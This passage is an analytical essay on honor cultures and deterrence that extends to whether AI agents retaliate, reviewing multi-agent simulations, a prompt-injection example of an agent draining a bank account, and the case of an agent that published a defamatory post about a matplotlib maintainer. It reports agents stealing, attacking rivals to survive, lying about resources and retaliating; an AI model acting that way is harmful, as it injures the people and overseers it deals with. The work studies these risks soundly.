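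The revival of feuding in Albania is hard to explain if people simply do what they grew up with, because most adults in 1991 had grown up under a government that punished it. Families must have remembered the code well enough to use it again. But poverty, looted weapons and disputes over land that the communists had confiscated could also have led to killings, and there is no comparable country that kept its police.

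If the official figures are roughly right, feud killings fell much faster than southern honor norms did. That could mean that reliable police can quickly suppress a revived custom, or that potential victims were hiding because they still feared being killed.

### What makes an authority worth calling?

In the break-even condition, a single number, *q*, represents the effectiveness of authorities, but it depends on several steps succeeding. Suppose the police come 80 percent of the time, a witness then agrees to testify 60 percent of the time, and the court returns the property in 70 percent of the cases that get that far. Multiplying these gives a *q* of about 34 percent, even though each step succeeds at least 60 percent of the time.

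The victim may also lose standing by asking for help, as in Nowak and colleagues' simulation. To extend our own earlier illustration, suppose each call for help lowers the defender's standing by *h*, measured in the same units as the resource. With a resource worth 1, the authority is then worth *q* − *h* to her instead of *q*. Fighting is worthwhile as long as *q* − *h* is below about 0.27, so the more standing she loses by calling, the higher *q* must be before fighting stops being worthwhile.

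| Standing lost by asking for help | Authority must succeed more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% of the time |
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| More than 0.73 | Even 100% isn't enough |

The court in the example would be just good enough if there were no shame in using it, so even a little shame would make it inadequate. Reducing the shame by 0.1 has the same effect as raising the court's success rate by 10 percentage points, and may be much cheaper.

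### Apologizing without losing face

The offender also has a reputation to protect, and many disputes end only when he admits fault. Lin, Caluori and colleagues (2022), in *From virility to virtue*, studied whether honor makes admitting fault harder. They searched more than 2.5 million speeches in the US Congress for 44 words and phrases such as "sorry" and "regret". The odds that a speech contained one were 11 percent lower for each one-point increase in the honor score of the speaker's home state. This is weak evidence, because a politician can regret a colleague's vote without apologizing for anything, and a score based partly on gun laws and executions may also reflect conservative politics.

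In a more direct comparison, Lin and colleagues asked 246 Turkish and 174 American students what they would say to a friend they had wronged, for instance by damaging something he owned. Over four such stories, the Americans made an average of 5.4 apologetic statements and the Turks 2.3. But their ratings of how much they wanted to apologize were much closer, averaging 4.3 for the Americans and 3.9 for the Turks. Some Turkish students may have wanted to make amends but not to say so outright. Lin and colleagues mention gifts and favors as possible alternatives, which their measures would have missed.

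In a survey of 361 American adults, those who valued honor more were less willing to apologize, partly because they feared looking weak. They were no more likely than others to think that apologies don't work.

Lin and colleagues then asked 519 Americans to imagine living in a future society. Some read that it valued protecting one's reputation at all costs, others that it valued moral integrity, and the rest that it valued entertainment. On a 7-point scale, average willingness to apologize was 3.3 in the reputation group, 5.7 in the integrity group and 5.5 in the entertainment group. They repeated the study with 402 people from southern states and got similar results.

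These instructions nearly determine people's answers, since someone who must look strong at all costs will hesitate to apologize. The experiment suggests approaches a mediator might try, such as meeting in private or presenting the admission as an act of integrity, but it doesn't show that a mediator could change what honor means to a man whose brother has just died.

Something like this happened on a large scale among Albanians in Kosovo in 1990, when students, professors and trade unions organized a campaign in which families publicly forgave their relatives' killers. One gathering reportedly drew 500,000 people. A family that forgives an enemy in front of a crowd, for the good of the nation, doesn't look afraid of him. Families weren't asked to give up honor or to trust the Yugoslav courts.

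### Who pays for the judge?

Courts and mediators need support from people who would rather leave the expense to others. In a 2024 model by Julien Lie-Panis and colleagues, concern for reputation can solve this problem even when it is too weak to prevent theft directly. Suppose a herder could gain 10 by stealing a cow, but the resulting gossip would lose him help worth 4 from his neighbors. Gossip alone won't stop him. Then the village asks everyone to contribute 1 toward a watchman, and refusing would lose him the same help as stealing. The herder pays, because 1 is less than 4. If the watchman's fines average 7 per theft, stealing would lose the herder 11 in total, which is more than he would gain, so he doesn't steal.

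The village uses gossip to enforce a small duty, and the resulting contributions support the enforcement of a large one. This works only if people respect those who contribute. Where they admire a man for needing no one's protection, they could use gossip against the watchman instead.

Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, study an authority that only announces who is in good standing. It can't fine anyone or return property. In their model, a person can give up *c* to provide someone else with a larger benefit, *b*. People earn good standing by helping those who have it or refusing to help those who don't.

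This rule fails without a shared judge. If you refuse to help a man you consider a cheat, a neighbor who thinks he is honest will consider you a cheat. As such disagreements accumulate, half the population approves of any given person whatever he does, so helping does not improve his reputation and cooperation collapses. Feuding families disagree similarly about whether a killing was justified.

A single public judge prevents this even if he makes mistakes. If his error rate is *u*, cooperation can resist cheats as long as *b*/*c* is above 1 + 2*u*/(1 − 2*u*). With errors in 5 percent of cases, the recipient's gain from help needs to be only about 11 percent larger than the helper's loss. If *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, people average 1.9 per round with the judge and 0 without him, so they would be willing to pay a tax of up to 1.9 per round to keep him.

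Some people will try to evade the tax. The judge can audit people and give evaders a bad reputation, so that others refuse to help them. This punishes evaders without anyone having to risk a fight. To keep otherwise cooperative people from evading, the probability of an audit must be higher than the tax divided by the maximum tax. A tax of 0.38, which is a fifth of the maximum, requires auditing people more than a fifth of the time. Someone also has to audit the judge, because he may take bribes.

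Kessinger and Plotkin deliberately leave out how such an institution starts, and they assume that everyone accepts its announcements. In a feuding society, each family might accept only the rulings that favor it, which is perhaps why the Paštrovići clans chose equal numbers of arbiters from each side.

### Can a country import the rule of law?

Nowak and colleagues conclude that law-based strategies fail where institutions are weak, which is often true for an individual. Someone who relies on a court that helps one time in ten will lose nearly everything thieves want to take.

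The claim is too strong when applied to a whole society. In Grosjean's study, German settlers lived under the same weak southern institutions but left no legacy of homicide. If Restrepo is right, the Mounties, who had the advantage of arriving early, brought law from outside and weakened violent customs that immigrants already had.

Couttenier and colleagues describe how local juries can weaken imported courts. Where people think a man should answer an insult with his fists, jurors from the community may let him off, and this leniency then encourages more violence. Two counties can therefore have identical laws but enforce them quite differently. This may partly explain why violence lasted in the mining counties after government arrived.

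The order of reforms probably also matters. A government can punish avengers before its courts are able to protect anyone. In the earlier example, where a fight lowers the defender's payoff by 3, a prison sentence that lowers it by another 2 makes retaliation a losing choice, even if the authorities never recover any stolen property. The killings would stop, but every challenger would take what he wanted, and victims would have good reason to resent the law.

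## How do AI agents behave where no authority enforces the rules?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as browsing, writing code, trading or sending messages, with little human direction. Most run on language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about insults and revenge. Agents bring habits to a new setting, as Scots-Irish settlers seem to have brought their customs to the American South. Researchers have recently put agents in simulated societies where they can rob and attack each other, sometimes with nobody to stop them.

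An AI agent can retaliate without following anything like an honor code. In the deterrence models, retaliation leaves the retaliator worse off at the time than yielding would, other people can find out about it, and it makes later attacks less likely. An agent's retaliation is honor-like if it has all three features and not if it has none. Cases with only some of them are harder to classify. Revenge that leaves the agent worse off but that nobody sees could come from something like the hot temper Robert Frank describes, while an agent that gains immediately from retaliating doesn't need a reputation to make it worthwhile.

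### A town with laws but no police

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built simulated towns of ten agents and ran each town for 15 days. The agents could work, talk, vote and pass laws. They could also punch each other, steal and set fire to buildings. The rules forbade these last three, but nothing enforced the rules. In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on the same model, and in a fifth the researchers mixed the models.

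| Model | Actions that were crimes, own world | Actions that were crimes, mixed world | Survivors in own world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 10 of 10 |

The lack of enforcement was the same everywhere, so it can't explain these differences. The Claude agents committed no crimes in their own world, but they lied more than the others, usually by claiming to have run out of credits when they hadn't. Akkil and colleagues think the Grok agents behaved better in the mixed world because their neighbors were more peaceful. This is possible, but that world had only three Grok agents, and the figures come from one run.

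The study didn't measure retaliation, so it is unknown how many punches were responses to earlier ones. It also gave agents little reason to deter thieves. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) examined the logs in *Guardrails Between Agents* and found that criminals gained nothing of value from their crimes. The deaths seem to have resulted from agents running out of energy, which they had to keep buying, rather than from violence.

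### Adding an authority

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town and added enforcement. They used a Grok model for every agent because the Grok world had been so violent, and did 79 main runs of two or three simulated days each. They designed the record-keeping system they were testing, so they have an interest in the results, but they published their hypotheses in advance and reported every run.

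In one of their experiments, punching or intimidating someone earned the attacker 80 points of influence, which raised the attacker's pay. Victims and witnesses could report crimes from anywhere in town. In half the runs, reports relied on witnesses and succeeded about as often as the police solve such crimes in New South Wales, Australia. In the other half, a signed record of every action proved any genuine report. The table gives totals for five runs of each kind.

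| | Witnesses | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proven | 21 | 36 |
| Punishments followed by another crime from the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |
| Crimes against agents who had reported one | 15 | 17 |

An agent called Anchor committed 86 percent of these crimes. Punished agents typically committed another crime within about an hour of simulated time. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that punishment didn't deter the agents who received it, but the punishments may have been too rare. An offender lost 210 points for a proven report of intimidation, the most common crime, so intimidation stopped being profitable only if more than 38 percent of cases led to a proven report. The actual rates for all crimes were about 14 percent with witnesses and 31 percent with the signed record, low enough that a perfectly calculating offender would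 also have continued.

But Anchor probably wasn't calculating. Its profile, which came from the original town, included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in another experiment, removing the benefits of influence made no clear difference to crime. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes with witnesses and 11 with the signed record. They may have responded to the greater certainty of punishment, or just to the researchers' statement that every reported crime would be proven.

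The attacks on agents who had reported a crime look like retaliation, but they didn't leave the attacker worse off, because it gained influence from them as from any other attack. Other agents could witness these attacks, but nobody tested whether the attacks made agents less willing to report crimes.

### When the authority cheats

Hyland-Wood and colleagues also studied what happens when an authority is corrupt. They divided the ten agents among three organizations and put one organization in charge of the platform that blocked crimes and judged reports. In five runs, this organization secretly let its own agents commit crimes, erased the evidence and upheld false reports against the others. Anchor, one of its agents, committed 71 crimes. The platform rejected all 42 genuine complaints and punished innocent agents 55 times.

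The victims did not start defending themselves, although the models of honor cultures suggest they would. Agents from the two honest organizations tried to attack members of the dishonest one 5 times, compared with 6 times when the platform was honest. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded.

This is weak evidence that agents aren't inclined to retaliate. The platform still blocked every attack by the honest organizations' agents, and the researchers had told all the agents that it would, so a victim who tried to hit back would have achieved nothing. But the agents could also have proposed expelling a member of the dishonest organization, and none did. They seem to have been slow to notice that the authority had failed them, and an agent has to notice that before it can decide to do without the authority. Two days may also have been too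 short for any agent to gain a reputation.

### Robbing, resisting and submitting

An older simulation, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), gave victims a choice much closer to the deterrence game. It used GPT-3.5, now badly out of date, to run nine agents who could farm, trade, or rob each other of food and land. A victim could resist, with a chance of winning that depended on the two agents' strengths, or concede and become the robber's permanent subordinate in return for protection from others.

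The agents usually ended up under a single ruler. Over 85 runs, robberies made up 39 percent of actions before one agent became ruler and 4 percent afterward. Before there was a ruler, victims resisted about four in five robberies.

Robbers also waited longer before their next robbery if the victim had resisted. This is the closest any of these simulations comes to showing deterrence, but there is another explanation. A robber whose victim concedes gains a subordinate, who can't refuse to be robbed again, so the next robbery could come sooner even if resistance never discouraged anyone.

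The other two conditions are also doubtful. An agent that resisted and lost gave up social rank as well as property, but conceding meant permanent submission, so it wasn't clear that resisting did an agent more harm than conceding. Agents remembered only their own encounters, so a victim who fought bravely could impress that robber but not others.

The agents' memories of their own defeats affected how soon they submitted to a ruler. In one run with the usual memory of 30 events, all the agents had submitted by day 21. When they could remember only one day, this took more than 90 days on average, presumably because they kept forgetting that they had lost.

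Dai and colleagues wrote an honor code into the agents' instructions, so their simulation can't show whether agents would develop one by themselves. They told each agent that it "would rather lose your life than suffer slander" and that it should concede only after losing to the same robber many times.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave agents much simpler instructions. In their harshest test, two agents had 20 units of energy each and no food. Moving used 2 units, staying still used 1, and an agent died when it ran out. Either could kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models in 50 percent, while the GPT-4.1 and Claude models never attacked.

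These percentages appear to come from only six trials each. They also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the researchers added a sentence telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell to 17 percent, or one trial in six.

In one trial, an agent that had already been attacked decided to strike back. It told its opponent, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." It stood to gain from the attack, and there was no third agent to learn about it. Killing the opponent would prevent another attack, but not through reputation. The agent resembles de Courson and colleagues' desperate thieves more than it does a man defending his honor.

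### Will agents lose something to hit back?

Laboratory games are better suited to answering this question. In a public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. In some versions, they can then pay to reduce another player's earnings. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares the punishment agents received in one round with the punishment they gave out in the next. The correlation was between −0.13 and +0.12 for models of every size, so there was little sign of revenge. However, the measure counts punishment of any player, so it could miss an agent that punished as much as before but switched targets.

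Other agents may not respond to costly punishment in the way deterrence requires, either. Punishment usually raises contributions in human groups, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that it lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports retaliation. Two agents each chose a quantity, and the more one chose, the less the other earned. When the researchers raised the opponent's quantity to 5.625, the agent chose 5. When they then cut it to 2.5, the agent lowered its own to 3.75.

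This retaliation was more profitable than holding back would have been. Under the payoff formula, the most profitable response to 5.625 was about 4.69. By choosing 5, the agent gave up only about 0.1 units of profit, whereas choosing 3.75 would have given up about 0.9. The researchers controlled the opponent, so its retreat doesn't show that retaliation worked.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments between language models that used the prisoner's dilemma. This game has a similar limitation. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and in any single round each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does. A player who answers a betrayal with another betrayal therefore gives up nothing in that round, although they may lose future cooperation.

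### Do other agents care?

A reputation for retaliation is useful only if others change their behavior because of it. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) reports an experiment in which agents decided how much money to entrust to someone who had, or hadn't, paid to punish a selfish person. They entrusted more to punishers, but the difference was about half as large as in a study of humans, and it almost vanished when the researchers didn't prompt the agents to think about what others were thinking. Punishing can therefore improve an agent's reputation among other agents. But the punisher was standing up for someone else, so the reputation may be for fairness more than toughness.

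Agents don't always use reputations sensibly. In *CoopEval* (2026), giving agents information about each other's past conduct produced much less cooperation than letting the same agents play together repeatedly. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Reputation also worked better when the game was likely to end sooner, although in the break-even condition a reputation is worth more when more encounters remain.

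Gossip seems to work better. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in several games, including the helping game from Kessinger and Plotkin's model, in which a helper gives up *c* so that another agent gains *b*. No two agents met twice, so no agent could return a favor directly. In theory, cooperation can last if everyone hears how each agent behaved and agents value the next round at least *c*/*b* times as much as the current one, or 20 percent as much if *c* = 1 and *b* = 5.

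Without gossip, agents running on GPT-4o mini helped 36 percent of the time, and those running on DeepSeek-V3.1 or LLaMA 4 Maverick never helped. When recipients could tell everyone how they had been treated, cooperation improved, and agents that kept refusing to help gradually stopped receiving it. This loss of help is closer to the ostracism that Chinese clans practiced than to the Pashtun code of revenge. The agents gave up nothing by criticizing someone, so their criticism doesn't meet the first condition for honor-like retaliation.

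AI agents sometimes settle disputes without an authority to enforce the rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe research by the AI company Anthropic in which agents with incompatible goals resorted to sabotage. But in a turf war, agents organized a contest, and the losers stood down. The winner had chosen performance measures that favored itself, and the losers apparently accepted them.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

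In February 2026, an AI agent appeared to retaliate against Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change meant to make the code slightly faster, and Shambaugh had closed the request. Willison (2026), a software developer, reports that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

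Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib required human involvement in new contributions, partly to limit the work for volunteers. He had also set this task aside to help beginners learn. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that the maintainers were already struggling with a flood of AI-generated code.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He said he hadn't ordered the post or read it before publication, and he apologized. He had run the agent with OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents, on an isolated machine with its own accounts, and had switched between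 models from different companies.

The agent's anonymous operator has good reason to play down his part in the attack. He also left the agent running for six days afterward and didn't explain why, according to a copy of Shambaugh's later post on the Longterm Wiki. Still, Shambaugh believes that the agent probably wrote and published the attack post on its own. In remarks quoted by Slashdot, he put the chance that a human was pretending to be the agent at 5 percent.

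The attack was public, but it didn't meet the other two conditions. The agent gave up almost nothing by writing the post, though it risked annoying people whose approval it needed. The post didn't get the agent's code accepted, and there is no evidence that it made other maintainers less willing to reject code from agents. Shambaugh also hadn't taken anything from the agent; he had only declined the code it offered.

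There are at least three possible explanations for the attack:

- **It was trying to get the code accepted.** Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into this. The agent put the link in the discussion of the rejected request, where he and the other maintainers would see it, which fits.
- **It was building a reputation.** The agent had a lasting name, an account and a blog, so other maintainers could have learned to fear it. But nothing in these accounts shows that it wanted to warn them. The blog post *Misaligned PRs* mentions that the agent later apologized, whereas people in honor cultures usually regain honor through defiance.
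- **It was imitating people.** Angry posts about unfair gatekeepers are common online, and a model can easily produce another one if its instructions point that way.

OpenClaw agents have a "soul" file describing their personality, which both the operator and the agent can edit. The standard version encourages an agent to have opinions and be resourceful. Shambaugh suggests that the agent may have interpreted the rejection as an attack on its identity and responded in character.

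Experiments show that giving AI agents a role can be enough to make them hostile. In *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (2026), which covers 1,920 simulated interactions, agents with the personality of a child who reacts aggressively to provocation showed a lot of anger and retaliation, but were about as empathetic as the nonaggressive agents. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents playing guards used dehumanizing language without being told to do harm.

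A mixture of the first and third explanations seems most likely, with the agent trying to get its code accepted and using a kind of argument it had learned from people. The operator's records might help settle this, especially if they show how the agent responded to other rejections and what its instructions were at the time.

The post did hurt Shambaugh. He estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually when the commenters had followed a link to its post instead of reading his. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotes that an AI had made up and attributed to him. If maintainers began to accept bad code to avoid such attacks, the attacks would work as deterrence, whatever the reason for the first one.

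### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the strength of enforcement while also measuring reputations for retaliation. An experiment could do both by having agents play the deterrence game repeatedly, using the numbers from the break-even example. Defenders could fight, or yield and ask an authority to return their property.

The researchers would vary how often the authority succeeded and how often other agents heard about a fight. At first, the challengers could be simple programs that leave known fighters alone and take from everyone else. If other agents hear about half the fights, defenders should then stop fighting once the authority succeeds 27 percent of the time. That threshold should be 60 percent if other agents hear about every fight. If they hear about none, fighting should never be worthwhile for defenders.

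Agents that care about their reputations should fight much more when others will hear about it, and should stop fighting as the authority gets better at enforcing the rules. If they fight just as often when no one else will hear about it, they are more likely to be imitating human anger. To check this, the researchers could describe the game in neutral terms in some runs and in terms of theft and insults in others. They would have to avoid giving any agent a personality like Anchor's.

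In a second stage, AI agents would replace the simple challengers. The researchers could randomly assign histories to otherwise identical defenders and see whether those given a history of fighting suffered fewer attacks. They should also count attacks on everyone, in case the challengers moved on to weaker targets. They would need many runs, since five runs with identical rules in one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' experiments produced between 2 and 123 crimes.

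## Would competition favor AI agents that retaliate?

Even if today's AI agents rarely retaliate at a loss, later ones might, because people keep the agents that serve them well and replace the rest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this a selection pressure. It suggests that competition may have helped make humans vengeful and could do the same to AI systems.

Personal agents are a good test case because they handle other people's money. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts the user connects. In December 2026, OpenAI extended access from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20. Like a herder, a Dot looks after something valuable among strangers, but the comparison is weaker in other respects.

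| Condition | Herder | Personal AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Something worth taking | Animals that thieves can drive off | Money, logins and private messages |
| An affordable way to hit back | Violence, at the risk of death | Bad reviews, refusing to trade, sabotage |
| A lasting identity | One name and face for life | An account that may last years or hours |
| A visible record | Gossip about fights | Ratings, mostly for finished work |
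| Attackers who choose their targets | Raiders look for weakly defended herds | Scammers can attack everyone at once |
| Weak enforcement | No police in the pasture | Banks and courts for many purchases, but less for deals between agents |
| Successful behavior being copied | Children and neighbors learn it over years | Developers can copy an agent in seconds |

The first condition clearly holds. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, notes that Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can get into a user's emails, logins and calendar. But unlike a herder, an agent can be made to hand over the property itself, which leaves nobody to retaliate. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message, and an agent that reads them may obey. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that is tricked this way into draining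 its user's bank account.

An AI agent can retaliate within seconds and without getting hurt, for example by posting a bad review. However, retaliation this easy may not hurt the attacker much. In the deterrence game, the chance of a fight needed to deter a challenger rises from 25 to 67 percent if he would lose only 0.5 in a fight instead of 3. An agent could do more damage by breaking into the attacker's systems, but its owner might then be held responsible for a crime.

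Attackers also probably wouldn't choose victims by how likely they are to retaliate. A cattle raider can attack only one herd at a time, so he has a reason to find out who fights back. A scammer has less reason to, because he can send the same prompt injection to a million agents at almost no expense. A fraud that takes more work, such as a long negotiation, gives him a reason to be selective, but he would probably look for agents that are easy to fool. Chan and colleagues suggest that weaker agents may be more vulnerable to injections from stronger ones.

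Online records tend to reward reliability rather than toughness. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes building agents' reputations from facts such as whether they finished a task on time, and keeping lasting records of misconduct. If an agent sabotaged another for cheating, its record might show only the sabotage. Fouka and Schläpfer's farmers, who keep track of who cooperates, would judge the agent the same way.

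### How long does an agent's identity last?

A reputation is useful only while other people can connect it to its owner. In the break-even condition, let *δ* be the probability that an agent's identity survives from one attack to the next. If no authority will help (*q* = 0), the condition becomes

*δ* > *c*/(*c* + *ov*)

With *v* = 1, *c* = 3 and *o* = 0.5, fighting is worthwhile only if the identity survives each period with a probability above about 86 percent, so it must last through six more attacks on average.

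| Change from the example | Identity must survive each period with a probability above |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Other people see every fight (*o* = 1) | 75% |
| Other people see one fight in four (*o* = 0.25) | 92% |
| Fights do much less damage (*c* = 0.5) | 50% |
| Fighting also brings an average legal bill of 2 | 91% |
| Ten agents share one reputation | 38% |

A period here is the time between attempts to cheat the agent, so the number of days an account lasts matters less than how often those attempts come. An account that lasts 30 days on average has about a 97 percent chance of surviving each period if the attempts are daily, but only about a 67 percent chance if they come every ten days.

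**Model updates** can weaken a reputation even when the account stays the same. Forlini reports that in November 2026 OpenAI began routing Dots' tasks among different models, and that it released two new models later that month. A Dot could therefore resist one cheat while running on one model and give in to the next while running on another. If updates led other people to disregard its record in a fifth of the periods, its identity would in effect survive only 80 percent of the time, which is less than the basic example requires.

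Developers may be able to preserve an agent's reputation for toughness through a model update by giving it a written identity that covers how to respond to theft. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) points out that an agent can continue after its model is replaced, and proposes tests of whether deployed agents keep to a written identity through authorized changes.

**Cheap new accounts** are harder to deal with. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) considers an agent's controller who earns a good reputation, uses it to take a large sum, then abandons the account and returns under a new name. Retaliation hardly affects him. If he keeps the 1 he took and loses only an account he can replace for 0.1, he gains 0.9 even from an agent that always retaliates.

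A victim known as an easy target could also open a new account, which would take fewer resources than fighting. This would work for a while, but if many victims did it, attackers would learn that newcomers are often weak.

Easily created accounts also make it possible to fake toughness. *Tempting the Agent* warns that one controller could run many agents to manipulate ratings, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes swarms of cloned agents that evade reputation systems. Someone could stage fights between accounts he controls and look dangerous without risking anything. Once attackers suspected this, even a record of real fights would no longer deter them.

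**Copies** could instead make retaliation more worthwhile. If people treat all Dots as one kind of agent, a single fight can protect many users, much as one act of revenge protects a family. With ten agents sharing a reputation, the survival probability needed for retaliation to be worthwhile falls from 86 to 38 percent. But the user whose agent fights bears the damage, while the other nine share the benefit. A developer could solve this problem by making every copy fight, as the head of a family might do with its members.

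The weakness of a shared reputation is that attackers can test it in private. Anyone with a $20 subscription could set up their own copy of Dot and try to rob it as often as they liked, whereas a Pashtun raider can't privately test how his neighbor would respond to a raid.

### Where the pressure would be greatest

The conditions for retaliation look most favorable among business agents that trade across borders under lasting names. A buyer in one country has little hope of suing a small supplier in another over $50. Cejvan (2026), in *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, reproduces a press release from the American Arbitration Association, a private provider of dispute resolution. The association says that deals between two agents typically lack verifiable terms, a clear jurisdiction and a path to recourse. It was launching a standard to fill this gap, so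 it had a reason to emphasize the problem, but its claim is plausible.

AI agents' speed makes enforcement harder. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that people often won't be able to oversee agents in real time, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. A court that takes six months to rule is little use to an agent that somebody tries to cheat every hour. Frequent dealings also give an agent more chances before its next update to gain back what it lost by building a reputation for retaliation.

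Selection can produce vengeful agents even if nobody wants them. Suppose a company runs several versions of a trading agent and keeps whichever loses least. If identities are permanent, an agent that fights in the basic example loses 3 and then saves an average of 0.5 on each later attack, so it breaks even after six. The company would discard the retaliators if it compared its agents after five attacks, but keep them if it waited for twenty.

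How the company measures performance also matters. *Multi-Agent Risks* warns that selecting agents by how well they do relative to others could favor spite, because one agent's loss then counts as another's gain. In the deterrence game, a defender who yields gets 0 while the challenger gets 1, so she does worse than he does. If she fights, both get −3 and they tie. If she is judged only against her opponent, she therefore does better by fighting, even if nobody else ever learns of it.

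This effect weakens quickly as the company compares her with more agents. If it compares her with the average of the challenger and one bystander, fighting lowers that average by 2 but her own score by 3. Choosing agents through head-to-head tournaments is therefore riskier than choosing them by total profit in a large market.

The outcome of selection also depends on the agents it starts with. *Multi-Agent Risks* describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a cooperation game over several generations, with later agents inheriting successful strategies. Populations of Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60 percent. These models are long out of date, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that the same competition will produce the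 same behavior in every population.

The most likely product of such pressure is probably a stubborn negotiator. *Multi-Agent Risks* mentions a seller who refuses a low but acceptable offer in order to get better ones later. Suppose an agent would accept anything above 6 and a buyer offers 7, so refusing loses the agent 1. Suppose also that half of these refusals become known, and that buyers who know about one offer 8 from then on. Refusing is then worthwhile if the agent's identity survives each period with a probability above 67 percent. The refusal is honor-like in the sense used earlier, since the agent gives something up, others can learn of it, and it discourages further low offers. It is also legal and does little harm.

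### Why owners may prefer something else

A herder who chooses to fight risks his own life. With an AI agent, a developer shapes the behavior, a user bears most of the losses, and either may be liable for damage the agent causes. *Multi-Agent Risks* suggests that developers could make agents less vengeful by changing their training data. It also calls vengefulness a cruder way to sustain cooperation than carefully measured punishment.

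The law on liability for agents' actions was still underdeveloped when that report appeared, but uncertainty alone may make a large company careful. If each fight carried a 10 percent chance of a legal claim worth 20, the expected loss from a fight would rise by 2, and the identity's probability of surviving each period would have to be above 91 percent instead of 86 percent.

For most purchases, the legal system is also easier to reach than it was for the FulBe herders. A Dot spends through its user's accounts, and Chan and colleagues note that US law already lets people dispute fraudulent credit card charges. In Cejvan's press release, Riley Hughes, head of the identity company Trinsic, agrees with two legal scholars that courts will apply existing doctrines to agents' transactions. In the original example, where *δ* is 0.9, fighting becomes a loss once an authority succeeds 27 percent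 of the time. Card disputes may well succeed that often, but attempts to collect an unpaid debt between two anonymous agents probably won't.

Agents also have better alternatives to fighting than herders do. A herder can't lock a pasture, but a user can set a spending limit or require her agent to ask before sending money to a stranger. Suppose such a safeguard stops a share *s* of attempted thefts. A tough reputation then helps only against the rest, so in the original example it is worth 4.5(1 − *s*) on average, compared with the 3 lost in a fight. If the safeguard stops more than a third of attempted thefts, an agent loses more by fighting than it gains. Safeguards work without witnesses or a lasting name, though some of the thieves they stop will try another agent.

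An agent that has been cheated can also switch to another supplier in seconds, whereas a herder can't easily find other pasture. Insurance could cover the remaining losses. Chan and colleagues discuss rollbacks, which undo an agent's transactions after a mistake or an attack, and suggest limiting them to users who pay a premium or part of the loss. Otherwise, users might stop watching their agents because someone else would cover the losses.

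Successful deterrence is also hard for users to see. If an agent's reputation keeps thieves away, its user has nothing to notice, whereas retaliation leaves her with an angry supplier and perhaps a bill. Users who judge agents by what they notice will therefore tend to undervalue retaliation, even where it works.

For personal assistants, I think these considerations outweigh the pressure to retaliate. The two are more evenly balanced for agents that have lasting names, trade with each other constantly and have no owner anyone can sue.

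### What if attackers can read the code?

An agent's code might make its threat to retaliate credible. If a challenger can read a defender's program and see that it will always fight, the challenger can believe the threat without knowing about any earlier fight.

He would have to be sure that the program he reads is the one that will run, and he would have to understand it. This is hard with a language model, because no line of its code is about revenge. *Multi-Agent Risks* notes that transparency of this kind had yet to find practical applications. A smart contract, a short program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically, is easier to check. It could, for example, make an agent forfeit a deposit if it failed to retaliate. But Chan and colleagues point out that blockchains can't reliably detect most events in the outside world, and that a user may be able to escape a commitment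 built into her agent by shutting it down.

Readable code also helps attackers. If a challenger's program takes the resource whatever the defender does, a defender who reads it before choosing her own program should yield. Whoever commits first therefore wins, but if both commit without first seeing the other's program, both get −3. *Multi-Agent Risks* calls this a commitment race.

Automatic retaliation is also dangerous when the program makes an error. In 2003, an automated US missile defense system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

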